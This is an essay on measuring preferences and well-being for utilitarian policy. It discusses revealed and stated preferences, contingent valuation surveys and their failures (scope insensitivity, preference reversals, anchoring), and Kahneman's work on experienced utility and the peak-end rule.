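| Wasabi | To impress his friends | Eat it if they are watching |

An observer also needs to know a person's beliefs to work out from her choices how strong her preferences are. Suppose a woman takes an umbrella to work, and carrying it lowers her utility by 1 unit. She takes it if the chance of rain, as she sees it, multiplied by the utility she would lose by getting wet, is more than 1. She may think rain is 50% likely and stand to lose 3 units by getting wet, or think it is only 10% likely and stand to lose 15. Either way she expects to lose 1.5 units by leaving the umbrella at home, so she takes it. A utilitarian deciding whether to build a shelter at her bus stop needs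 to know whether she would lose 3 units or 15, but can't tell from this choice alone.

The observer could rule out the first explanation by knowing that she had just read a forecast of 10% and that she trusts forecasts. Experimenters can often ensure that they know what participants believe. Choi and colleagues told participants how the payment worked, so beliefs about the odds should have varied little. Beliefs are harder to establish outside the laboratory, especially for large decisions. A student's choice of degree depends on what she thinks each course will lead to, and she may be badly wrong. A related difficulty for machines that infer preferences has been stated as an impossibility theorem.

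People also have preferences about things they never get to choose. Someone who buys a lottery ticket would rather win the first prize than the second, but she can choose only whether to buy the ticket. The father in the earlier example prefers that his sick daughter recover, but nothing he chooses will make her recover. Many of the outcomes a utilitarian has to compare are like this. In the town that can afford either a pool or a bus route, the council chooses, so neither resident makes a choice that would directly reveal her preference, and the obvious remedy is to ask them both.

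### Patterns of choice or states of mind

Some economists see no problem here, because they do not think that preferences are anything more than patterns of choice. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended this position in "The case for mindless economics" (2008). Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, summarize it in three claims:

- Only people's choices count as evidence for or against an economic theory.
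- Two theories that predict the same choices have the same content.
- A theory should describe choices, ideally as the maximization of some function.

In an example quoted on the blog Noahpinion (2015), Gul and Pesendorfer say that only a person's choices can reveal how averse she is to risk, and that no physiological examination could measure it. Ken Binmore, a British economist, likewise thinks that preferences only summarize choices and don't cause them.

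Philosophers call this view behaviourism. The opposing view, mentalism, is that a preference is a state of mind and a choice is an action. Daniel Hausman, who treats preferences as evidence of well-being, is a leading mentalist.

Beck gives two arguments against behaviourism. The first is the problem of belief. If Sam's preferences were just his choices, we could identify them from his choices alone, and we cannot. The second concerns explanation. Economists often say that someone chose a dish because she preferred it, but if her preference is just her choice, this means that she chose the dish because she chose it.

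A behaviourist can reply that beliefs are part of the circumstances of a choice. Preferring falafel to kebab then means choosing falafel when one believes it is falafel. The philosopher Francesco Guala objects that this brings back the psychology behaviourists wanted to avoid, because an economist would need to know what people believe to say what they prefer.

Thoma defends behaviourism in a different way. Someone might drink coffee on most days but tea before an important meeting, to keep calm. To fit both choices into one consistent ranking, an economist must distinguish tea before a meeting from tea on a quiet day. Thoma thinks people rarely form such detailed preferences before they choose, so the preferences in economic models are not states of mind. She adds that economists who say nothing about the mind can apply their theory more widely and don't have to wait for psychologists to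 agree.

Beck answers that a state of mind need not be conscious. According to functionalism, a preference is whatever plays a certain causal role in producing choices, and economists can study that role without knowing how the brain carries it out. He imagines an economist who watched the coffee drinker only on quiet days. The rule "coffee over tea" would perfectly summarize the choices the economist saw, but it would be wrong about what makes her choose, and it would fail on the day of the next meeting.

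Dietrich and List object to the rule about evidence. Archaeologists use pots and pans as evidence of how people lived, and economists can likewise use choices as evidence about something other than choices. They also need not use only one kind of evidence. *How mindless is standard economics really?* goes further and argues that even standard economics has content that no general choice procedure can reveal.

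The view that suits economists may depend on their purpose. An economist forecasting coffee sales may need only a reliable pattern in people's choices. Dietrich and List report that the philosopher Samir Okasha favours the behaviourist view for advising people how to choose.

A utilitarian who wants to count satisfied preferences needs the mentalist reading. A company that always picks the cheapest supplier chooses consistently, so an economist can write down a utility function for it. But the company has no mind of its own, and nothing goes better or worse for it in the way a life goes better or worse for a person. If preferences were only patterns of choice, it would be hard to say why a utilitarian should count the preferences of its customers but not those of the company.

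Gul and Pesendorfer might well accept this, since they do not offer revealed preferences as a measure of well-being. According to Dietrich and List, Gul and Pesendorfer are sceptical of judging policies by anything beyond Pareto efficiency. A situation is Pareto efficient if no change could give some people an outcome they would choose over the present one without giving anyone else an outcome they would reject. Checking this does not require adding anything up across people. Noahpinion notes that Gul and Pesendorfer also oppose using psychology to introduce new measures of well-being, such as happiness.

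On the mentalist reading, choices are still evidence, but other evidence counts too. Dietrich and List quote Harsanyi, who wrote in 1955 that we can judge another person's utility by what she chooses and by how satisfied or dissatisfied she seems, whether or not she puts it into words.

We may infer a person's preference correctly and still learn little about their own well-being, as with the woman who gave away her sandwich. People also choose out of duty or tradition, so no definition of preference can closely match both what they choose and what is good for them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out.

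## Asking people what they prefer, and checking the answers

The town council could ask its two residents about the pool and the bus route. A stated preference is one that economists infer from what a person says he or she would choose or pay. *Review of Contingent Valuation of Environmental Goods* (Whitehead, 2024) reports that most economists would rather work from actual choices. But there are no actual choices to study when a fishing site does not exist yet, and someone who is glad that a distant wilderness survives may never do anything that shows it. Economists call what the wilderness is worth to such a person its non-use value, and only surveys can measure it.

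### Three ways to ask

Contingent valuation is a survey method for finding people's willingness to pay, the most that they would give up for some change. The interviewer describes the change and how people would pay for it, for example through a tax, and then asks about money in one of four ways:

- An open-ended question asks people to name the amount themselves.
- A bidding question starts from one amount, which the interviewer raises or lowers until the answer changes.
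- A payment card lists amounts to pick from.
- A yes-or-no question names a single amount, which varies at random from person to person.

The yes-or-no question, framed as a vote, has become the norm. A panel of experts recommended it to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration in 1993, according to the economist Kevin Boyle's later foreword to *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992). Economists think this format gives people a reason to answer honestly, provided that everyone would have to pay if the plan passed and that the survey might influence the decision (Lewis, Richardson and Schuhmann, 2025). Suppose the council proposes a tax of €25 a year for the bus route. A resident who values the route at €40 does best to vote yes, and one who values it at €10 does best to vote no. If the council instead asked residents how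 much they would pay, the first resident might say €500 to get her bus, expecting never to pay that much.

The drawback is that each answer contains little information. A yes to €25 shows only that the route is worth at least €25 to her. Economists therefore look at how the share of people who say yes falls as the amount rises. Suppose 80% accept €10, 50% accept €25, 20% accept €50 and nobody accepts €100. The average resident would then pay at least

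0.8 × €10 + 0.5 × €15 + 0.2 × €25 = €20.50,

because 80% would pay the first €10, 50% would pay the next €15 as well, and 20% would add another €25. On a graph of the share of yeses against the amount, average willingness to pay is the area under the curve.

The estimate is too high when people say yes whatever the amount. In a survey about a seabird sanctuary, Whitehead estimated a 36% probability that a respondent had ignored the cost, and correcting for this halved the estimate of average willingness to pay. Poor data can also leave a very wide margin of error. Whitehead complains that one group of critics published an estimate of $434 with a confidence interval from $234 to $2,062. The survey they had copied gave $279, with an interval from $245 to $328.

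The second way of asking is a choice experiment, in which people choose between options that differ in a few listed features, usually including the price. It suits projects that could take several forms, because it gives a value for each feature. A common statistical model gives every feature F a weight β, and relates the weights to the probability P of choosing option A over option B:

ln(P(A) / P(B)) = Σ β_F (A_F − B_F)

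Here A_F and B_F are the amounts of feature F in options A and B. Suppose the council offers a bus every 10 minutes for €2 or a bus every 20 minutes for €1, and a resident's earlier answers imply a weight of −0.1 for each minute between buses and −0.5 for each euro. The more frequent bus gains 1 for the ten minutes saved and loses 0.5 for the extra euro. The net difference of 0.5 means she would choose it about 62% of the time. Dividing the weight for a minute by the weight for a euro gives €0.20, the value to her of each minute less between buses.

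In this model, people who answer consistently get large weights and people who answer carelessly get small ones. A careless resident therefore looks like someone who cares little about buses. The ratio of 20 cents a minute is unaffected, because carelessness shrinks both weights in the same proportion.

The third way is to ask people to rank several options or features. This requires no prices, so it is useful where money seems out of place, and one ranking of eight items replaces 28 questions about pairs. But a ranking doesn't show how strongly people prefer one item to another. People may also misdescribe what guides their choices. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), people chose which of two patients should receive a kidney, and later rated and ranked the features that had influenced them. The people with the most stable answers had relied on few features,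 but reported that more had mattered.

Whichever way economists ask, people may promise money they would not pay. Boyle cites a review of 28 studies that compared hypothetical payments with real ones. The median overstatement was 35%. The error was smaller for some familiar goods. One experiment with strawberries found no significant difference, and three with deer-hunting permits found overstatements of 25%, 33% and zero. Reminding people of their income and of other things they could buy seems to reduce the overstatement.

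Amounts of money are not yet utilities, because a euro matters more to some people than to others. Before including an answer in a utilitarian sum, we also need to check that it accurately records that person's preferences.

### More birds for the same money

People who want something should usually be willing to pay more for a larger amount of it. Economists call this sensitivity to scope. Desvousges and colleagues tested it with three versions of a questionnaire about migratory waterfowl that die in waste-oil ponds in the United States. The versions differed only in the number of birds. The government could make the owners cover the ponds with wire nets, which would raise the price of oil products and most other things. The researchers approached people in two shopping malls and asked them the most their household would agree to pay each year in higher prices.

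| Bird deaths prevented each year | Share of the region's birds, as described | People | Mean payment | Median payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | Much less than 1% | 288 | $80 | $25 |
| 20,000 | Less than 1% | 286 | $78 | $25 |
| 200,000 | About 2% | 281 | $88 | $25 |

The mean payment was only 10% higher for a hundred times as many birds, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. Individual answers varied so widely, from nothing to $1,550, that the survey could have missed a real increase of up to about $37, though not a doubling.

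Exxon paid for the study. Its tanker *Exxon Valdez* had spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989, and the company expected the authorities to use contingent valuation to calculate what it owed. William Desvousges later wrote that he had thought the survey would pass such a simple test and was surprised when it failed.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had predicted this kind of failure in the 1980s. With Jack Knetsch, he argued that people who answer such questions are buying moral satisfaction, and that a good cause gives about the same satisfaction whatever its size. Carson replies in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* (1997) that motives are irrelevant as long as people would really pay. That may be enough for an economist who wants to predict a referendum, but a utilitarian has more reason to care about the motive. If people are paying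 to feel that they have done their part, their $80 measures how much they value that feeling and is little evidence of how much they value 2,000 birds.

Carson also criticizes the study itself. People filled in the questionnaire on their own in a mall, and they may have seen little difference between "less than 1%" and "about 2%". After dropping the most extreme answers, he found a statistically significant rise in payments of about $8 for each additional percentage point of birds saved. Even then, payments did not rise at every step.

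Schkade and Payne used the same questionnaire with 87 people who thought aloud while they answered. The means were $84, $62 and $122. Carson found that leaving out the two highest answers changed the means to $54, $62 and $88, which is the expected order. The groups had only 28 to 30 people each, so two answers could change the order of the means.

Larger collections of studies give mixed results. Carson counted over 30 tests with separate groups and disputed the critics' claim that people are generally insensitive to scope. In *Do contingent valuation estimates of willingness to pay for non-use environmental goods* (2017), Burrows, Newman and colleagues reviewed 111 studies of environmental goods and found that 54% failed the scope test. The failure rate was 49% in studies up to 2001 and 59% in later ones.

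A survey can also pass when payments rise very little. For 21 of the studies, Burrows and colleagues could calculate an elasticity, the percentage by which payments rise when the benefit rises by 1%. It was below 0.2 in twelve of them and above 0.5 in only three. At an elasticity of 0.2, people pay about 15% more for twice the benefit. In *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, Faria Lopes and Kipperberg (2020) asked people what they would pay to prevent oil spills of four sizes in Arctic Norway. In their basic analysis, payments differed significantly only between a very large spill and a small one.

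Whitehead objects that Burrows and colleagues left out studies in which the same person values several amounts and can compare them. He also sees no objective reason to call an elasticity of 0.2 too low. The oil company BP funded the book containing Burrows and colleagues' review after its spill in the Gulf of Mexico. Whitehead had worked for the state of Florida on its case against BP.

He is right that theory does not fix a correct elasticity. The first thousand birds may well matter more to someone than the last thousand. But a person would need odd values to care about the first 2,000 birds and hardly at all about the next 198,000. More likely, many people in the malls answered a vaguer question, such as how much they would give to help birds. Showing each person several numbers of birds helps them notice the number, but it may also prompt them to offer more just to look consistent.

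### Prices that contradict choices

The way we ask people what they prefer should not change which option they rank higher. *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971) tested this in three experiments with 261 male undergraduates. The students were given pairs of bets, each with a safer bet that had a higher chance of winning and a riskier bet that had a larger prize. They first chose the bet they preferred from each pair and later put a price on each bet separately. Many who had chosen the safer bet put a higher price on the riskier one, a pattern called preference reversal.

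Suppose a woman would rather have a 90% chance of €10 than a 10% chance of €90, but values the first bet at €8 and the second at €12. Her choice implies that the first, safer bet is better for her, but her prices imply the opposite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument from Frank Ramsey that someone with such preferences could lose money without limit. If she owns the riskier bet, a trader can swap it for the safer one, which she prefers. He can then buy the safer bet from her for €8 and sell her the riskier one for €12. She then owns the same bet as before but has €4 less, and he can repeat the trades.

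In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), the economists David Grether and Charles Plott repeated the experiment with several changes of method. The reversals persisted through all of them, according to Collins and James (2015). In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same pattern among casino patrons in Las Vegas, including for bets on which players lose money on average.

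Random mistakes would go in both directions, so they cannot easily explain why people so often overprice the risky bet in particular. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards. Someone who adjusts too little will overprice a small chance of €90. In *The causes of preference reversal*, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman similarly argue that people give the prize more weight when they set a price than when they choose, because the price and the prize are both amounts of money.

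Their explanation makes the price seem like the mistake, but choosing may also distort the answer, for example by drawing attention to the chance of winning. Nobody has a third measurement free of such effects. If a council found that its residents preferred the pool when they voted but the bus route when they named a price, it would have to decide which method to trust.

The order of questions can matter just as much. Carson reproduces results from a telephone survey in which Kahneman and Knetsch asked people what they would pay for better rescue equipment and personnel. People who heard only this question offered $123 on average. A second group first offered a sum for disaster preparedness in general, then said how much of it was for rescue, an average of $75. A third group first offered a sum for environmental services as a whole, then said how much of it was for disaster preparedness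 and how much of that was for rescue. They assigned an average of $14 to rescue, with a median of $1.

Carson points out that economic theory allows this. Someone who has already promised money for a larger package has less left, and the package may meet some of the need. The answers can therefore be reasonable, but the council still doesn't know which number to use. People valued rescue equipment nearly nine times as much when it came at the start of a list as when it came at the end, and the survey's designer chooses the order.

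### Misleading numbers and wordings

An answer should also not depend on a number that has nothing to do with the subject. Psychologists call the influence of such a number anchoring. By the 1980s, anchoring was a known weakness of bidding questions, because people tended to give higher final answers when the interviewer started with a higher amount. In a survey about water quality in the Monongahela River in Pennsylvania, a bidding question that began at $125 appeared to produce higher answers than an open-ended question, although the $125 was no evidence of what cleaner water was worth to anyone. Economists largely abandoned bidding questions because of this weakness.

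The yes-or-no question does not fully avoid this, because it also mentions an amount. Whitehead describes critics' analysis of four versions of a choice experiment that differed only in their costs. Willingness to pay was higher in the versions with higher costs. He objects that the survey had 44 versions, which its designers meant to analyse together to cover the full range of values. People may also have responded to the cost because they assumed that a more expensive programme would do more. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to use a number that could not carry information.

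Small changes in wording can have large effects. Carson quotes a 1951 experiment in which 82% of people agreed that something "should" be done to make it easier to pay medical bills, but only 63% agreed that something "might" be done. He thinks this shows that people read questions carefully, since the two words mean different things. But a survey writer who missed the difference could report either figure as public support for the same policy.

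Sometimes people give the opposite of the answer they mean without noticing. In one Roper poll, which used a confusing double negative, 22% of Americans appeared to say that the Holocaust might never have happened, and another 12% were unsure. When Roper asked again in plainer words, the figures were 1% and 8%. Repeating the original question might not have caught the error, because the same people could have made the same mistake twice. It helps to ask about the same preference in both directions, once as what people want and once as what they would reject. A related failure is choice blindness, in which people do not notice that an experimenter has secretly replaced their choice with the option they turned down.

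### The same question on another day

A person with a settled preference should give the same answer when asked again. Desvousges and colleagues describe a study in which an economist named Loomis sent the same people the same questionnaire about preserving Mono Lake in California in April 1986 and January 1987. The two sets of answers had a correlation of about 0.70, and the amounts they said they would pay did not change significantly. People who named a large sum the first time usually did so again, though far from always. Desvousges and colleagues add that consistent answers can still be wrong.

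Keswani and colleagues repeated their questions much more often. They invited people to five online sessions, each with 60 choices between two imaginary kidney patients. The patients differed in eight features, such as the number of children who depended on them, the years of life they would gain and how long they had been waiting. Six of the choices came up twice in every session, with the features in a new order and the patients on different sides of the screen, so that people would not recognise them. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 completed at least three sessions and passed all the attention checks.

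For each repeated choice, the researchers measured how often people departed from their usual answer. The average ranged from about 6% to 20% across the choices. People were most consistent when nearly everything favoured one patient. In one such case, the first patient would gain five more years of life than the second, but compared worse on all seven other features, including two past violent crimes and severe obesity. People were less consistent when each patient had several advantages. For example, in one choice the first patient had waited longer, had no criminal record and could work more hours, while the second had four dependent children rather than two and would gain more years of life.

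Someone who answered every time by tossing a coin would still give one answer more often by luck, and would depart from it only about 34% to 38% of the time over the six to ten repetitions in this study. The 20% rate for the hardest choices is therefore more than halfway from perfect stability to guessing.

The study is a limited guide to what people want for themselves, because the participants were mostly deciding for strangers in imaginary cases. Doctors might also have answered differently. But the sessions were only about two days apart on average, which left little time for a lasting change of values, so there is no obvious reason to prefer a participant's first answer to the later ones.

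### Noise, construction or no preference

The failed checks have at least three possible explanations, and each gives a utilitarian something different to do.

One explanation is that people have real preferences but report them with noise. They get tired, misread a line or press the wrong button. In the model used for choice experiments, a person picks the better option almost every time when the gap between the options' scores is large, and only slightly more than half the time when it is small. This fits the kidney study well, since people changed their answers mostly in the hard cases.

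Keswani and colleagues instead think the link with difficulty shows that the changes are more than random noise. But random errors would also produce this link, because a small error is enough to change a close decision. The weights people gave to the features differed more between sessions that were further apart, which is better evidence against pure noise. That trend was weak, with a correlation of −0.12.

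Asking the same question several times reduces the effect of random errors. If someone gives her true answer 80% of the time and her errors are independent, the majority of five answers will match her true answer about 94% of the time. Repetition does not help with errors that always go the same way. If a woman overprices risky bets every time she is asked, her average price will still be too high.

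Preference reversals and anchoring therefore suggest a second explanation, that people often have no ready preference and construct one when they hear the question. The OECD quotes the economist Jerry Hausman as saying that people "invent their answers on the fly", so it is better to have no number than one from a contingent valuation survey. He would rather rely on experts.

A utilitarian can use a preference that someone constructs only when asked, provided she constructs it from the facts. A resident who has never thought about a new clinic may form a good preference once she knows what it would treat and what it would cost, just as people often decide what they want only after reading a menu. But if she constructs her preference from the opening bid or the question's place on the list, the surveyor can influence the result without meaning to, and more careful statistics will not remove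 the influence.

Even when people become more consistent, it can be hard to tell why. In the kidney study, the 147 people with the steadiest answers, and to some extent 49 others, relied more and more on their most important feature as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues suggest that they may have been working out what they really thought, or that they may have been tired and looking for a short cut. The later answers are better in the first case, and the earlier ones in the second. The choices alone don't show which explanation is right, so the researchers recommend also asking people for their reasons.

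Defenders of stated preferences reply that people answer badly because they have had no practice and nothing is at stake. Experimenters can put something at stake by asking a person for the lowest price at which she would sell a bet and then drawing an offer at random. If the offer is at least her price, she sells at the offer, and otherwise she plays the bet. She gains nothing by exaggerating, because if the bet is worth €8 to her and she asks for €12, she will miss an offer of €10 that she would have liked to accept.

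Paying people for their decisions did not by itself remove preference reversals. Grether and Plott seemed to find more reversals when they paid people, though others have since questioned their measure. *The preference reversal phenomenon* (Grether and Cox, 1996) combined payment with repetition, feedback and markets, which made reversals less frequent, according to Collins and James. The economist Daniel McFadden similarly argues that people need to gain experience by answering several valuation questions, and Whitehead now designs his surveys that way.

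The reply works well for things people buy repeatedly. A shopper who pays too much for bad coffee finds out and can try another brand. But surveys are most useful where people can't learn this way, such as for bird deaths they will never see or a clinic the town will build only once. Asking people several questions in a row gives them practice in answering, but no experience of what their answers lead to. The casino patrons presumably had both practice and real losses, and they still reversed their preferences. Training in a market may also teach people what a bet usually sells for, which is another number that can influence their answer.

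The third explanation is that a person has no preference between the options because she cannot rank them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, some gaps in a ranking can be filled in exactly one way, which the person could find through more information or thought. Others can be filled in several ways, and nothing determines which she will reach. Others cannot be filled at all. For example, a person may be unable to say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda, however long she thinks about it.

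Surveys that require an answer hide such gaps in people's preferences. Someone who cannot rank two kidney patients still has to pick one, and may pick the other two days later. Her answers would look exactly like those of someone who is indifferent between the patients, or someone with a slight preference whose answers vary a lot at random.

A small improvement to one option can help to show whether someone who cannot decide is indifferent. Suppose a resident cannot decide between the pool and the bus route, and the council adds a free swimming lesson to the pool. If she was indifferent, she should now prefer the pool, because the lesson improves an option that was already exactly as good to her as the bus route. If she likes the lesson but still cannot decide, she was probably not indifferent. The improvement has to be large enough to notice. The Encyclopedia mentions a row of 1,000 cups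 of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, though anyone can taste it between the first cup and the last.

The council could also let people answer that they cannot decide, and ask those people whether more information would help. If it would, the council can supply it and ask again. If a resident has considered everything and still has no ranking, no utility function represents her preferences, because a utility function needs a complete ranking. Any number the council then enters for her is one it has chosen itself.

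## Measuring how people feel

A resident who cannot rank the pool and the bus route may still enjoy one more than the other. If the town counts feelings, it can include her before she forms a preference, but it has to measure how she feels. Economists mostly gave up on measuring feelings, partly because they thought nobody could observe another person's. *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) reports that they also thought it unnecessary, because rational people who want to feel good will choose whatever makes them feel best, so their choices already show what that is. The paper rejects both reasons but leaves open whether feelings are all that matters.

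### The two toasters

One thought experiment involves a man with severe amnesia who owns two toasters. The one on the right works normally, but the one on the left shocks him when he takes out the toast. He gasps and pulls his hand away, so the shock clearly hurts. By the next morning he has forgotten it and is again indifferent between the toasters.

The toasters have the same decision utility for him, which is the weight an outcome has in a person's choices. They differ in experienced utility, which is how pleasant or unpleasant an outcome feels. An economist with a complete record of which toaster he used each morning could not detect the pain from it.

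Kahneman and colleagues distinguish several kinds of utility that concern experience:

- Instant utility is how good or bad a person feels at one moment.
- Remembered utility is how good or bad she later judges a whole episode to have been.
- Predicted utility is how good or bad she expects an episode to be.
- Total utility is how good or bad the episode was overall, calculated from her instant utility throughout it.

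Researchers can ask people how they feel now, how they remember feeling and how they expect to feel. But these answers alone don't give total utility, because someone has to choose and defend a rule for combining feelings at different moments.

### Adding up the moments

The obvious rule is to multiply the intensity of each feeling by how long it lasts and add up the results. In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth imagined a perfect instrument that continually recorded a person's pleasure as a curve. The person's happiness between two times would be the area between the curve and the zero line.

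Suppose the resident who visits her brother in a nursing home rates how she feels throughout the afternoon, from −5 for very bad to 5 for very good, with 0 for neutral.

| Part of the afternoon | Hours | Rating | Hours × rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus to the nursing home | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Visit | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| Bus home | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Whole afternoon | 2 | | −2 |

If she spent the same two hours on a trip to the pool, with an hour at 3, half an hour at 1 and half an hour at 0, the total would be 3.5.

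Kahneman and colleagues show what we have to assume to use a sum like this. They begin with three assumptions:

- Adding a neutral period to an episode leaves its total utility unchanged.
- Feeling better at some moment, with everything else the same, never lowers the total.
- If one episode is better than another, putting the better one in the other's place improves any longer stretch of time, whatever comes before or after.

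Together with a technical condition on continuity, these imply that total utility ranks episodes by

∫ v(u(t)) dt,

where u(t) is instant utility at time t, and v is a function that never decreases and gives 0 for a neutral feeling.

We need the function v because the ratings might show only which moments are better, not how much better. For example, if we take the ratings at face value, an hour at −2 is worse than an hour and a half at −1, because the totals are −2 and −1.5. But if a feeling she rates −2 is only 1.2 times as bad as one she rates −1, the hour totals −1.2, and the longer episode, at −1.5, is worse.

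To do without v, we need to replace the third assumption with a stronger one. If two episodes both improve by the same number of points for the same length of time, their ranking must stay the same. A step from −2 to −1 then counts as much as a step from 3 to 4. My sum for the resident's afternoon relies on this assumption.

The rule also ignores when a feeling occurs. An hour of pain this year counts as much as an equally painful hour in ten years, and a pleasant ending gets no extra weight. Economists often allow people to discount the future, because the near future seems more important to someone making a decision. Kahneman and colleagues reply that the total is not calculated from any particular point in time, so no part of it counts as the near or distant future.

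The third assumption concerns feelings rather than activities, so it can hold even though the appeal of an activity depends on what came before it. A long walk in the afternoon is more attractive if you spent the morning at a computer than if you spent it playing tennis, and someone tired from tennis would give the walk a lower rating. The ratings must include all such effects.

Finally, the scale has to keep its meaning over time, which Kahneman and colleagues admit is unlikely when we compare a person's experiences as a baby with her experiences as an adult. They have more confidence in its zero point. In a standard demonstration, a person puts each hand in a different pail of warm water, one warmer than the other. Eventually neither hand feels hot or cold. The neutral feeling is the same at both temperatures, and they think a neutral mood could serve as a fixed point in the same way.

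### What people remember

Asking the resident in the evening how her afternoon went would be much easier. Kahneman and colleagues summarize several experiments that suggest her answer would be a poor guide to the total.

Fredrickson and Kahneman showed people sixteen short, plotless films. Half were pleasant, such as views of a coral reef, and half were unpleasant, such as an amputation. Each film had a version of about 45 seconds and another of about two minutes, and each viewer saw half the films in the long version. Viewers moved a sliding knob to show how they felt from moment to moment, and afterwards rated each film as a whole.

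The average of a viewer's most intense feeling and her feeling near the end predicted her overall rating well, with a correlation of 0.77 for pleasant films and 0.69 for unpleasant ones. This pattern is called the peak–end rule. Once the researchers accounted for this average, the film's length made almost no difference to the rating (correlations of 0.06 and −0.02), which they call duration neglect. Viewers might have thought the question was about the most extreme moment, so the researchers asked another group which unpleasant clips to put on a videotape to minimize future viewers' overall suffering. Length had no effect on their rankings either.

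Redelmeier and Kahneman found the same thing among patients having a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible tube, at a hospital in Toronto. The patients reported their discomfort every 60 seconds and later rated the total amount of pain. Their ratings correlated at 0.67 with the average of their discomfort at its peak and at the end, but at only 0.03 with the length of the procedure, even though the lengths varied a great deal (mean 23 minutes, standard deviation 13).

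If the rule is correct, a doctor could improve a patient's memory of a procedure by adding some milder pain at the end. Redelmeier and Kahneman tested this with 682 patients. For half of them, chosen at random, the doctor left the instrument in place for about a minute after finishing the examination. The extra minute was mildly uncomfortable, but for many patients less painful than the minutes before it. Patients who had the longer procedure remembered it as significantly less bad than the others did.

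The same bias affects choices. In another experiment, 32 people held one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, they did the same with the other hand, but then kept it in for another 30 seconds while the experimenter secretly warmed the water to 15°C. Half did the short trial first. When they then had to repeat one of the trials, 69% chose the longer one.

For 21 of the participants, the warmer water clearly reduced the pain. Their average rating, on a scale from 0 to 14, fell from 8.5 at 60 seconds to 4.4 at 90. If the pain was worst at 60 seconds and then fell steadily, the two ways of scoring the trials disagree:

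| | Short trial | Long trial |
|---|---|---|
| Total pain | Pain of the first 60 seconds | The same, plus 30 × 6.45 ≈ 194 |
| Average of peak and end | 8.5 | (8.5 + 4.4) / 2 = 6.45 |

Seventeen of the 21 chose to repeat the long trial. Among the other 11, whose pain hardly fell, only five did. The experimenters repeated the study with 37 new people who did not have to rate their pain during the trials, and 65% chose the long trial.

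The participants do not seem to have had a hidden reason for wanting the extra pain. They all took their hands out as soon as they could, and none described the last 30 seconds as pleasant. Most also knew how long each trial had lasted. In unpublished experiments, people who compared descriptions of a long and a short trial side by side almost always preferred the short one. Kahneman and colleagues think that people judge an episode by a typical moment, put together from the peak, the end and a few other moments, without taking the episode's length into account.

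The episodes in these studies were short, participants did little but sit through them, and none mixed pleasure with pain. So we can't assume that people remember a job or a marriage by its peak and its end. But the studies do refute the claim that choices always reveal what will feel best. People learn from experience by remembering it, so they can learn to choose what they remember as better even if it felt worse.

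A researcher can avoid errors of memory by asking people how they feel at the time. In experience sampling, a beeper goes off at intervals during the day, and each time the person notes her mood. Where this is impractical, Kahneman and colleagues suggest asking her separately how long an episode lasted and how she felt on average, then multiplying the two. The Day Reconstruction Method also relies on memory, but only of the day before.

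### Feelings that outlast the episode

Read (2025), in *Back to Kahneman*, doubts that we can often use the total for an episode to judge which choice was better. Kahneman and colleagues wrote that their method applies only where "a separate value judgment" makes experienced utility relevant. Read suggests that we can make that judgment only if the ratings include everything the person feels and the episode doesn't change the rest of her life.

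The colonoscopy studies may fail both. The patients rated their pain, but they may also have felt fear, hope or curiosity. And people go on having feelings about an experience after it ends. Kahneman described a man who was enjoying a recording of a symphony until it ended with a terrible screech, which the man said had ruined the whole experience. Kahneman thought it had ruined only the memory, since the man had already enjoyed most of the music. Read points out that remembering is also an experience, and that the man will feel disappointed each time he thinks about the recording. Pleasure can also begin before an event, as when someone looks forward to a party for weeks.

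Read could not think of any episode that leaves the rest of a life unchanged. He provisionally concludes that there may be few cases, or none, in which total utility determines what is best, except for a whole life measured by methods we don't yet have.

The trial with 682 patients supports part of his argument. The researchers hoped that a less unpleasant memory of the procedure would make patients more willing to have another colonoscopy if they needed one. If the next examination found a cancer early, the benefit would far outweigh the extra minute of discomfort, which the sum for the first procedure counts as a pure loss. A utilitarian can include this benefit by also adding up later moments, which is necessary anyway to compare whole outcomes. The argument gives less support to choosing the longer cold-water trial, because I find it hard to believe that a slightly milder memory of cold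 water made much difference to anyone's later life.

According to *Happiness fast and slow* (2024), Kahneman eventually came to favour measuring life satisfaction instead of momentary feelings. Life satisfaction is how satisfied people say they are, on reflection, with their life as a whole. A council that followed him would ask each resident one broad question instead of many narrow ones.

### Whether people know how they feel

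Both approaches rely on people's reports about their own minds. Kahneman and colleagues argue that pleasure and pain are no more private than the loudness of a noise, which psychologists have long measured. The intensity people report often rises as a power of the physical strength of the stimulus, and the curve has a similar shape for different people. This also holds for the pleasantness of sugar solutions and the pain of electric shocks. If people were making up numbers, their answers would not follow such regular curves.

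Other people's judgments are another check. For 53 of the colonoscopy patients, an observer rather than the patient estimated the discomfort every 60 seconds. The average of the observer's peak and end estimates correlated at 0.71 with the patients' own later evaluations. The doctors who performed the procedures also rated each patient's overall discomfort, and their ratings correlated at 0.67 with the patients'.

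This is good evidence that people can report pain. But pain is probably the easiest feeling to report, because it is hard to overlook. An observer may also be able to see it, since a patient in pain may wince or groan. Moods are harder to report. A woman may be tense all afternoon because of a neighbour's drill and notice it only when the drilling stops. If a beeper had prompted her an hour earlier, she might honestly have answered that she felt fine, and an observer might have seen nothing wrong either.

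A question can also direct attention to the wrong thing. Read gives the example of asking someone at a party how happy she is. She may consider how much she is enjoying the party and leave out the medical results she is worried about.

Two people can also agree because they make the same mistake. The doctors neglected duration just as their patients did. The doctors' answers about whether a patient should have had more anaesthetic had a correlation of only 0.05 with how long the procedure had taken.

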